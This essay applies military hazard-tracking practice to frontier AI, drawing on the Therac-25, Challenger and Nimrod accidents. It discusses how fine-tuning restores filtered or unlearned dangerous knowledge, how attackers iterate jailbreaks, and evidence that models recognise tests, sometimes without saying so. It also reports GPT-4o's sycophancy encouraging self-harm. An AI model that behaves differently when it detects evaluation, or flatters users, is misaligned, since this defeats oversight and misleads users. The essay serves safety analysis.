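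The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-rays required a much stronger electron beam, and a turntable moved equipment into its path to convert the beam to X-rays and spread it out. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware to prevent this, but AECL relied much more on software in the Therac-25.

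In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected one of the small switches the computer used to detect the turntable's position, so they changed the design to cope with a failed switch. AECL then claimed that the new design was at least 100,000 times safer, but it also told the American regulator that it could not be firm about the cause of the accident.

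Even if the calculation was right about the switches, it measured the improvement against a cause AECL had only guessed at. The machine's software had at least two other faults that could cause an overdose.

One of the faults injured two patients in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, and both died from their injuries. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, the machine could fail to register part of the change and deliver the wrong beam. The other fault injured a patient in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, and the patient died that April. The software checked the turntable's position only if a counter was not at zero, but the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the machine skipped the check.

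As with Challenger, the failed condition was verification. AECL did install a change, but it had no evidence that the change would prevent the accident that prompted it. The company's earlier safety analysis, from 1983, had the same weakness on a larger scale. It left out software errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion without justifying the number.

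AECL's confidence in the machine also affected how it handled new reports. In December 1985, after the company had modified the machine at Yakima, a patient there developed an unexplained burn. The hospital asked whether the Therac-25 could have caused it, and AECL replied in February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have done so. The first Tyler overdose happened less than a month later.

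### Poor discipline or closure itself

One explanation for all this is poor discipline, meaning that these organizations ignored rules that would have made closing hazards safe. MIL-STD-882E takes the opposing view that closing a hazard itself weakens attention to it. If discipline is the whole problem, an AI developer that can meet the conditions for closure may safely close its hazards, but if the standard is right, even a careful developer should avoid doing so.

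There is a strong case that discipline would have kept the records accurate. Russell described the normal procedure at Marshall as making the correction, verifying it and only then closing the problem. Nobody who followed that procedure could have closed the O-ring entries. Crossrail's separate status for a contractor's closure request would also have caught the mistake. At the Nimrod meetings, one person reading the reports and asking about the open hazards might have been enough. Leveson and Turner recommend procedures that AECL lacked, including audit trails and a proper investigation at any hint of a problem that could cause an accident.

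But an accurate log would not necessarily have prevented the accidents. Before the Challenger accident, managers had allowed six flights with the problem marked open, and the Nimrod entry was accurate when officials signed off the safety case. Poor discipline could still explain both accidents if discipline includes acting on the log as well as maintaining it. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the explanation very hard to refute, since almost any accident involves somebody who should have acted differently.

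The drafters' view fits some of the evidence better. AECL replied to Yakima as a company would if it believed it had already dealt with overdoses. The ministry did not recognize how dangerous the ducts were after the rupture on the other Nimrod, although the aircraft's 30-year record may explain this better than any particular signature does.

Witnesses and commissioners in the Challenger hearings disagreed about whether closing an entry weakens attention to the problem. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had warned in July 1985 of a catastrophe, defended the request to close the entries as a matter of bookkeeping. He said a task force and the flight reviews were already following the problem, and a third list wasted people's time. Joseph Sutter, an aircraft engineer on the commission, objected that removing the problem from a list could reduce the pressure on senior managers to support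 the task force. The task force did need support, as one of its members had begun a report in October with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

Boisjoly has a good point about lists in general, since duplicate entries take up time that engineers could spend on the hazard. But Sutter was probably right about this list. Wear described the tracking system as a double check in case the project overlooked something, and it could serve that purpose only if it stayed independent of the project's other reviews. Closing the entry removed the reminder from the one review where it might have mattered.

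Marshall's complaint about Thiokol's "very poor" closure record suggests a way to combine the two explanations. Judging a contractor by how many problems it closes gives it a reason to close them early, which makes good discipline harder to maintain. The fault then lies partly in how managers use the word "closed", even if the rules for closing an entry are sound.

After the Nimrod accident, Britain mostly tried to improve discipline. The government created the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator that DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's procurement and support organization, counts among the most significant results of Haddon-Cave's review. The ministry's guidance still allows projects to close hazards. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", which Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* explains was meant to stop people from assuming safety at the outset.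 According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the review found that safety cases could become self-fulfilling prophecies and that people failed to keep them up to date. If a reassuring title can make engineers less curious, marking a hazard "closed" probably can too.

Three accidents cannot show how often this happens. These cases are famous because people died, and inquiries then searched the files for mistakes. Nobody searches as hard through the files of a program that closed its hazards and had no accident, or one that kept every hazard open and had an accident anyway. Only Challenger involved an entry formally marked "closed", and that closure probably did not change the decision to launch. The Nimrod's hazard had a reassuring rating, and AECL was mistaken about its own repair.

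The cases show that a hazard can be marked "closed" without being controlled, or stay "open" without anyone acting on it. The accident reports do not show whether closure itself reduces attention, because they do not compare similar programs that did and did not close hazards. Researchers would need to make that comparison and count how often each program went back to old entries, found new mitigations or missed warnings.

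## Whether an AI hazard can be eliminated

Eliminating hazards would avoid most of the failures behind Challenger, the Nimrod and the Therac-25, because nobody has to keep watching a hazard that no longer exists. The second step of the argument against closing AI hazards is that developers cannot eliminate a frontier model's hazards while it is in use. Whether that is true depends heavily on how the hazard is worded in the log.

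### Level F and the order of precedence

The Department of Defense added probability level F, "Eliminated", in the 2012 edition of its standard. This level applies only when a mishap cannot occur, so a battery with a one-in-a-billion chance of catching fire stays at level E, "Improbable", however well it does in tests.

The standard's order of precedence ranks five kinds of mitigation from most to least effective. The AI examples below show one way to apply it.

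| Kind of mitigation | In the drone | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard by design | A battery that cannot burn | An agent with no means of paying for anything |
| Alter the design to reduce the risk | Fireproof walls between the cells | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data |
| Add engineered features or devices | A circuit that cuts the charging current | Filters that block requests and answers |
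| Add warning devices | A heat alarm | Alerts to staff who watch for misuse |
| Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Instructions to charge outdoors | Rules that users agree to follow |

No doctrine, training, warning or protective equipment can bring a hazard to level F. That rule covers only the weaker kinds of mitigation, but under the definition of level F, filters and charging circuits cannot do so either, because they can fail and allow a mishap to occur.

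"Training" in this rule means training people, such as the ground crew. Training a model to refuse requests is hard to place in the order. It resembles a design alteration because it changes the model itself, but the model usually keeps the ability it has learned not to use, just as a crew member trained not to smoke near the battery is still able to. Feakins and colleagues treat this kind of training as an imperfect way to reduce risk that may need further guardrails.

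Refusal training cannot reach level F under either classification. The choice still matters because of the standard's advice not to rely on the lowest kind of mitigation alone for severe hazards. A developer that called refusal training a design alteration could rely on nothing else and still follow that advice. Since the order is supposed to reflect effectiveness, it seems better to rank refusal training by how well it holds up, which puts it well below a true design change. (How developers test refusals and filters is a separate question.)

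### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model that never learned how to make a weapon doesn't need safeguards to prevent it from revealing how. Feakins and colleagues doubt that developers can completely design out this capability for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because there is too much training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how effective filtering training data can be. They trained several language models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions of it. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers in which a model stores what it learns, and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

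The filter started from a list of 6,178 terms taken from papers on subjects such as dangerous viruses. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the suspect documents in the last phase of training and restored some of them. Even the version that needed the most computation increased the total by less than 1%, so the amount of data is less of an obstacle than Feakins and colleagues suggest.

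The team then tested the models with biology questions, as a harmless proxy for testing their knowledge about weapons. On multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%, where guessing would give 25%. In a harder format, where the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered one 24%, which is about chance. The average score on tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, at 56.1% without the filter and 55.5% with it.

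The team also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, usually on far fewer examples. Safeguards that developers add after the main training typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the withheld subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material.

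This is an impressive result, but it falls short of level F. The list of terms caught about 98% of the relevant documents in the team's tests, so some would have stayed in the training data, and models can learn from surprisingly little text. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

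A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts beat every defense the team tried. The team points out that someone who can search for the information gains little from having a model search for it. That reply is good if the answer is in one abstract, but weaker if the model can collect fifty papers and explain how they fit together.

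In 2026, Rathi and Radford made filtering much stronger by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

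In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined data filtering with active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on filtered data, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The resulting model, which had about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but an attacker could still undo the suppression with about one ten-thousandth as much data as the roughly 20 billion tokens used in the original training.

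*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn from protein sequences and that someone might misuse to design pathogens. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the performance of even the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, for at most about $80 of computing time.

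Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. The true cost is probably higher, because they assume that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would restore the knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that the models resisted an attack of that length. Maiwald and colleagues also assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the main obstacle, since the documents and questions behind their tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. Viral protein sequences, by contrast, are mostly public.

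Another of the protein experiments casts more doubt on reaching level F, because it shows that a model can gain part of a withheld ability from permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, which the filter had never excluded. They then tested how well it predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The fine-tuning closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the original unfiltered one on one set of tests, and 33% on another.

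It would be unfair to require that nobody could ever teach the model what it lacks. Putting a flammable battery into the drone that was designed without one wouldn't show that the original design could burn, and a fine-tuned model is likewise a new configuration. If the developer keeps the weights private and controls all fine-tuning, relearning matters mainly as evidence about what the model already knew. If anyone can download the weights, people will predictably modify the model, so the developer has to include modification in the assessment.

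But even for an unmodified model, the developer would have to show that the knowledge is absent, and test questions can only sample what a model has learned. Filtering therefore counts as a design alteration. It is also unlikely to help much with the hospital attack, because defenders need the same skill at finding software flaws in order to repair them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists offensive hacking among the abilities that filtering may not be able to separate from beneficial ones.

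### Removing knowledge after training

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call machine unlearning. The strictest version, exact unlearning, requires the altered model to be statistically indistinguishable from one trained from the start without the unwanted data. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), this is computationally infeasible for large language models. The definition is also hard to apply to a dangerous skill because, as *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out, a capability may come from training records that nobody can identify.

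Practical methods only approximate this, and the knowledge tends to come back. One common method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), pushes the model's internal response to a forbidden subject toward a random pattern and is meant to leave its other responses unchanged. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to restore medical knowledge after RMU as after token filtering.

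Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to an already filtered model. At a billion parameters, this raised the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needed to restore the model by only about half. Before the attack, the RMU model had done worse on medical questions than any other model they compared, including the one that proved far harder to restore. A developer who tested the models without attacking them would have judged the RMU model the safest.

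A more durable method is to apply unlearning to one model and then train a fresh model to imitate it, a process called distillation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), the fresh model relearned harmful abilities at about the same rate as a model trained on filtered data. Unlearning followed by distillation can therefore work about as well as filtering, but it requires training another model, and that model can still relearn the harmful abilities.

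Xu and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before claiming to have removed something. Part of their test, slightly simplified, is:

V(p, a, h) ≤ ε, for every path p, attack a and time h

Here V measures how much influence the removed material still has. A path is any route by which it could affect the system, such as the model's weights, a stored memory or a search tool. The time h is measured from removal, so the developer has to test again after later updates. The limit ε is the largest influence the developer will allow. Xu and colleagues conclude that tests of models don't yet establish removal across outside memory and later updates. Even if a system passed, the material could still have an influence of up to ε, and level F allows none.

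### Removing a tool, a permission or a connection

For a payment, ε can be zero, because a bank either accepts an agent's credentials or rejects them. Tools and permissions are therefore the most plausible place to eliminate a hazard.

Suppose a company has an AI agent that compares suppliers and places orders with the company's card. The hazard is that the agent can spend money by mistake. An instruction to ask before buying is a procedure, which the agent may ignore or misunderstand. A limit of $500 per order makes a mishap less severe. To eliminate the hazard, the company would have to take away the payment tool and the card, so the agent could only write a shopping list and an employee would place the orders.

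The company would also need to look for other ways in which the agent could pay:

- A shop's website may have stored the card under an account that the agent can still use.
- The card number may survive in the agent's memory or in an old email that it can read.
- The agent may have a key to a cloud computing service that charges by use.
- A second agent that is allowed to make payments may accept requests from the first.
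- The agent may be able to change its own permissions.

These are paths in Xu and colleagues' sense. They argue that revoking access to a tool needs a different test from deleting a record or changing an answer, and they warn that an outside party's confirmation doesn't prove that it has removed anything. If a shop says it has deleted the card number, the company should still cancel the card, so that the bank rejects the number wherever a copy survives.

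Once the company has blocked all these paths, the hazard "the agent makes a payment from the company's accounts" can reach level F for that configuration. The company doesn't have to predict how the model will behave, because the payment will fail even if a stranger tricks the agent into attempting it. The evidence consists of accounts, keys and network connections, which engineers can list and inspect far more easily than what a model has learned.

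This works only if the agent cannot get new credentials. An agent that can run code and find software flaws might steal a card number from another machine on the same network. In that case the separation is a barrier that could fail, and the mishap is Improbable at best. An administrator could also restore the payment tool by changing one setting, so the log entry has to name the exact configuration.

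The company also loses something, because it wanted an agent that could place orders. The drone engineers had the same problem when every battery that couldn't burn was too heavy for the drone. An agent can often do without one particular tool, but it is much harder to remove a model's general ability to write software and still have a product people want.

### Withdrawing the model

A developer can also take the whole model out of service. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside evaluators found that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily, and that it encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI responded by going back to an earlier version.

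The rollback removed that update's hazard from ChatGPT, but the tendency to flatter remained because the earlier version had also learned from people's ratings of its answers. Feakins and colleagues give increased sycophancy as an example of a risk that a developer might accept when training a model this way.

Governments can also force a withdrawal. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned to service on 1 July. Customers were not exposed to the models' hazards for those 19 days. But because the models returned so soon, their weights and capabilities had almost certainly survived the withdrawal.

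The Department of Defense standard requires programs to assess hazards in every mode of a system, and it lists storage and operation as examples of modes. A withdrawn model whose weights the developer keeps is in storage. Customers can no longer misuse it, but someone could steal the weights, employees could run the model internally, and the developer could put it back on sale.

The standard also treats disposal as part of a system's life. For a model, disposal would mean deleting every copy of the weights, including backups, versions saved during training and versions fine-tuned later. A developer has good reasons not to do this. OpenAI could go back to the earlier GPT-4o only because it still had that version, and investigators may need the exact model that caused an accident. If the developer keeps the weights, the log should list storing them as a hazard, with its own mitigations against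 theft and unauthorized use.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer dispose of the model. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from one website. OpenAI could remove its own copy and ask websites to do the same, but it can't reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Those people can also switch off any filter that came with the model or fine-tune away its refusals.

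Developers have to eliminate a hazard in such a model before publishing it. Casper and colleagues report that researchers tried a form of filtering, the obvious method, on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Withdrawing a model also does little to refute the claim that developers cannot eliminate hazards while a model is in use, because a withdrawn model is no longer in use.

### Narrow and broad hazards

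Whether a hazard can reach level F depends largely on how much its description covers.

| Hazard as the log describes it | Can it reach level F? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a payment from the company's accounts | Yes, in a stated configuration | The agent has no way to pay and no way to get one |
| The agent causes the company to lose money | No | An employee may follow its bad advice |
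| ChatGPT users get flattering answers from the withdrawn GPT-4o update | Yes, while the update is out of service | OpenAI no longer runs that version for them |
| ChatGPT flatters users into harmful decisions | No | Other versions can have the same tendency |
| The model recites a withheld laboratory method from memory | Not on present evidence | Filters miss some documents, and tests only sample what the model knows |
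| The model helps someone attack a hospital | No, while it remains good at software | Attackers and defenders need the same skill |

One objection is that narrow wording only moves the hazard somewhere else. A dishonest or careless company could write a separate entry for every way of paying, mark fifty of them eliminated, and lose as much money as before. Its log would still look better than one with a single honest entry marked "Open".

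The objection is much stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Taking away the agent's card prevents many mistakes like ordering 500 printers instead of 50, because an employee now sees the number before buying anything. But a fraudster who can no longer make the agent pay will try something else, such as having it write a convincing false invoice for the employee to pay. The company may then be almost as likely to lose money to fraud, even though the first hazard is gone.

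In the drone log, a battery that cannot burn eliminates the fire hazard, but a propeller could still kill a member of the ground crew, so an engineer would not mark "death of a crew member" as eliminated. The company can likewise keep the broad entry open, list the payment hazard under it as eliminated, and rate the broad hazard again. If the engineers cannot justify a lower probability or severity for the broad hazard, eliminating the payment hazard has probably just moved the risk.

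Developers can therefore eliminate some narrow hazards of a frontier model in use by taking away tools and permissions, but they do not appear able to eliminate the hazards that cause the most concern, such as the attack on the hospital. Those hazards come from general abilities that customers pay for, so a developer that wants to keep selling the model has to rely on safeguards that only reduce the risk.

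## Verifying safeguards that cannot be tested exhaustively

When a safeguard reduces a risk but does not eliminate it, confidence in the safeguard should depend on the evidence that it works. The third step of the argument against closing AI hazards is that developers cannot adequately verify the safeguards on a frontier model. They cannot test every possible request, but that alone does not establish this step, because nobody tests other complex systems exhaustively either.

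A simple program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need 585 years to try them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10^500 different requests of exactly 100 tokens. Exhaustive testing is impractical in both cases, so the number of possible inputs does not by itself make AI a special case.

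### What the standard asks for

The Department of Defense requires programs to verify mitigations through "appropriate analysis, testing, demonstration, or inspection". The word "appropriate" leaves the program to decide how much evidence is needed. A contract can add Task 401, which requires the contractor to test a mitigation if analysis or inspection cannot show whether it is adequate. The contractor must also consider causing failures on purpose, as the drone technicians did when they overcharged spare battery packs. If a safety test is not feasible, the contractor recommends an alternative, such as an engineering analysis, a comparison with a similar system or a simulation.

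The drone engineers can learn a lot from a few tests because they understand the circuit. If it trips at 4.3 volts and at 4.5 volts, they have good reason to expect it to trip at 4.4. We have much weaker grounds for predicting how a language model will behave between tested cases. Changing one word of a request to Codex could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions people made throughout its development, and that tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step. They criticize safety arguments for AI that rest mainly on the developer's failure to find problems at release. The criticism is fair, but a developer that doesn't understand its model in detail has to rely on testing more than an aircraft maker does, so it matters how much a test that finds no problems can show.

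### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard fails with an unknown probability p each time someone tries to get past it, and testers try n times without a failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

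The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or up to about 300 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers need about three million clean trials. If they see one failure in n trials, the bound is about 4.7/n.

A developer can automate three million trials, but a person or an automatic grader must also judge three million answers. If an automatic grader misses half of the harmful ones, the true bound is twice the calculated one. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, people have 3,000 answers to check by hand.

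The standard's probability levels describe how often a mishap occurs over the life of an item or a whole fleet, while the rule of three describes failures per use. A bound of one in a million from the rule of three is therefore not comparable with the standard's Improbable level, which generally means less than one in a million. An optional appendix lets programs count mishaps per missile firing, flight hour or year of service rather than over a lifetime, and the program must document the numerical definition it chooses.

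The choice matters a great deal for an AI service. If the service handles a billion requests a day and one in a million gets past the safeguards, it fails about 1,000 times a day. The standard describes a Frequent mishap in a fleet as "continuously experienced". Most of the 1,000 failures would harm nobody, because the answer was useless or the user did nothing with it. But to convert the failure rate into a mishap rate, the developer would have to estimate how often a bad answer leads to a death, and no test of the safeguard measures that.

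### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of testing for software that lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered systems required to fail no more than about once in every ten million to one billion hours. By the rule of three, bounding the failure rate at one in a billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years.

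Engineers had hoped to get around this with redundancy, but Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can simply assume separately written programs fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in 100 million. But programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and checking independence to the required precision takes about as long as testing the whole system.

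The same objection applies to layers of AI safeguards. If refusal training and a filter each fail on one harmful request in 1,000, both may fail together more often than one time in a million, the product of the two rates. A request disguised well enough to get past the refusals may well get past the filter too.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993, Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean test says about the future. Suppose that engineers begin with no idea of the failure rate λ and treat every rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is:

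∫ t e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2, with λ running from 0 to infinity

The first factor is how plausible each failure rate is after the test, and the second is the chance of running another t hours without failure at that rate. A year without failure therefore gives only even odds of a second. To be confident about a period much longer than the test, engineers need other strong evidence, such as the quality of the design work. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could ever support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

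*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) reports that civil aviation's guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. They instead require a more rigorous development process for software whose failure would do more harm. Airliners therefore fly with software whose failure rate nobody has measured to the standard that the hardware must meet. The Therac-25's safety analysis, which gave an unexplained figure of four in a billion, shows the danger of including a probability anyway. The aviation approach is hard to apply to AI because it checks code against written requirements at every stage, and a model that learned its behavior from data has no such requirements for most of what it does.

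Pai expects aviation authorities to set numerical targets for machine-learned components, and gives the example of a camera system that warns pilots when they are taxiing toward a "no entry" sign. The target allows the system to fail to confirm a sign twice in every 10,000 flights. By the rule of three, about 15,000 representative flights without such a failure would support that figure, which is a practical amount of testing. The target can be this loose because the pilot is also looking for the signs, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure. A safeguard against attacks on hospitals would need a much stricter target.

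### People who look for failures

The camera system has another advantage, which is clear from Pai's definition of failure probability:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) × Pr(x), summed over every input x

Here 1(x) is 1 if the model responds wrongly to x and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs. The result depends on the inputs as much as on the model. Unlike airport signs, which don't change to evade a camera, attackers change their requests until one works, and they can then reuse and share it. A request that defeats the safeguard might be one in a billion in ordinary traffic, but the safeguard may fail nearly every time for someone who has found that request and keeps sending it.

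Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, three million attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success, which is the rule of three in reverse. Littlewood and Strigini's result implies that if attackers draw on the same kinds of request as the testers, and there is no other evidence about the safeguard, attackers who make as many attempts as the testers did have about even odds of getting past it, and on a popular service they can easily make more.

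A developer can limit attempts, for instance by suspending accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. This helps only if the attacker can't open new accounts faster than the developer suspends them.

Testers can at least measure how much effort it takes to bypass a safeguard. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises tests by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, which the government describes as roughly a 40-fold improvement. Longer resistance is not a guarantee, since people have later defeated safeguards that survived long testing by experts.

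### Models that recognize a test

A charging circuit behaves the same way in a laboratory as on an airfield, but some products behave differently when they are tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their full pollution controls only during them. A language model can learn to recognize a test without anyone programming it to, and it may then behave differently.

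*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was asked to classify 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest.

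These scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test on its own, because Li and colleagues asked outright whether each session was a test. The real sessions also came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. About 11% of the variation in the answers depended on which model had produced the session, not on whether it was a test. Even so, 0.76 is well above chance.

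The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in February 2026, includes measurements by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute compared the model with two predecessors from 2025:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognized a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
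| Mentioned, without being asked, that it was in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newest of the three was the best at recognizing tests and the least likely to mention them. A developer who searched only a model's written reasoning for remarks about testing would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, also showed significant awareness of tests and did not always put that awareness into words.

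A model's ability to recognize tests matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and the evidence on that is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) found that reasoning models sometimes change their behavior when they detect a test. Some try to pass it. Others comply more readily with harmful requests because the consequences seem unreal, so a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal features of Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. But in experiments on models with public weights, adding or removing remarks about testing in the written reasoning changed the answers only slightly.

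Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception and similar behavior, examined early versions of Opus 4.6. It found nothing egregious, but the model so often remarked on being tested that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment and said its tests should not count as evidence in either direction.

A model that recognizes the test environment and behaves differently there is a worse problem for the rule of three than an unlucky choice of test requests. The model can do this in every trial, in which case more clean trials add nothing. Making tests more like real use is a better remedy. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on 9,000 past requests from its own programmers and flagged no sabotage. If the requests were representative and the reviewers would have noticed sabotage, the rule of three puts the rate below about one in 3,000. That bound is modest, but it is probably more trustworthy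 than a lower one from tests the model could recognize.

### Forecasting failures from small tests

Testers can learn more from each request by measuring how close it came to producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the chance that a request produces the harmful behavior its "elicitation probability". A model may refuse two requests when a tester sends each one once, but one might produce the harmful behavior once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a billion.

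Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and larger collections of requests contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse in these steps:

1. Take a sample of 100 to 1,000 requests and measure each one's elicitation probability, p.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten requests with the highest scores.
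4. Fit a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of how rare such a score is in the sample.
5. Extend the line to a larger number of requests and convert the score back into a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

In an invented example, the worst request in a typical hundred succeeds once in a million attempts, and the worst in a typical thousand succeeds once in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. Under the forecasting rule, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in requests:

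| Number of requests | Chance of success for the worst request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failures. According to the forecast, 100,000 requests would probably include one that an attacker could repeat about 60 times with a good chance of success.

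Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance and used small samples to predict the worst request in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

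To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, although many other wordings would be just as harmful. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the team sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and predicted whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts. The predictions were correct 75% of the time.

This is much better than waiting for the first failure, but it doesn't solve the problem of attackers. The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to the model and users find new uses for it. Developers can sample from past traffic or a small trial release, though this can't capture uses that nobody has thought of yet. The experiments also extended the line by at most a factor of 1,000, while going from 1,000 test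 requests to a billion real ones would extend it by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at that scale, but checking it would be too expensive.

Small elicitation probabilities are difficult to measure, because a request that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will usually take thousands of attempts to succeed once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method called importance sampling, which needs far fewer. Researchers make an unsafe version of the model, collect its answers, and weight each answer by how likely the original model is to produce it compared with the unsafe version. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate a rate of that size from 500 samples.

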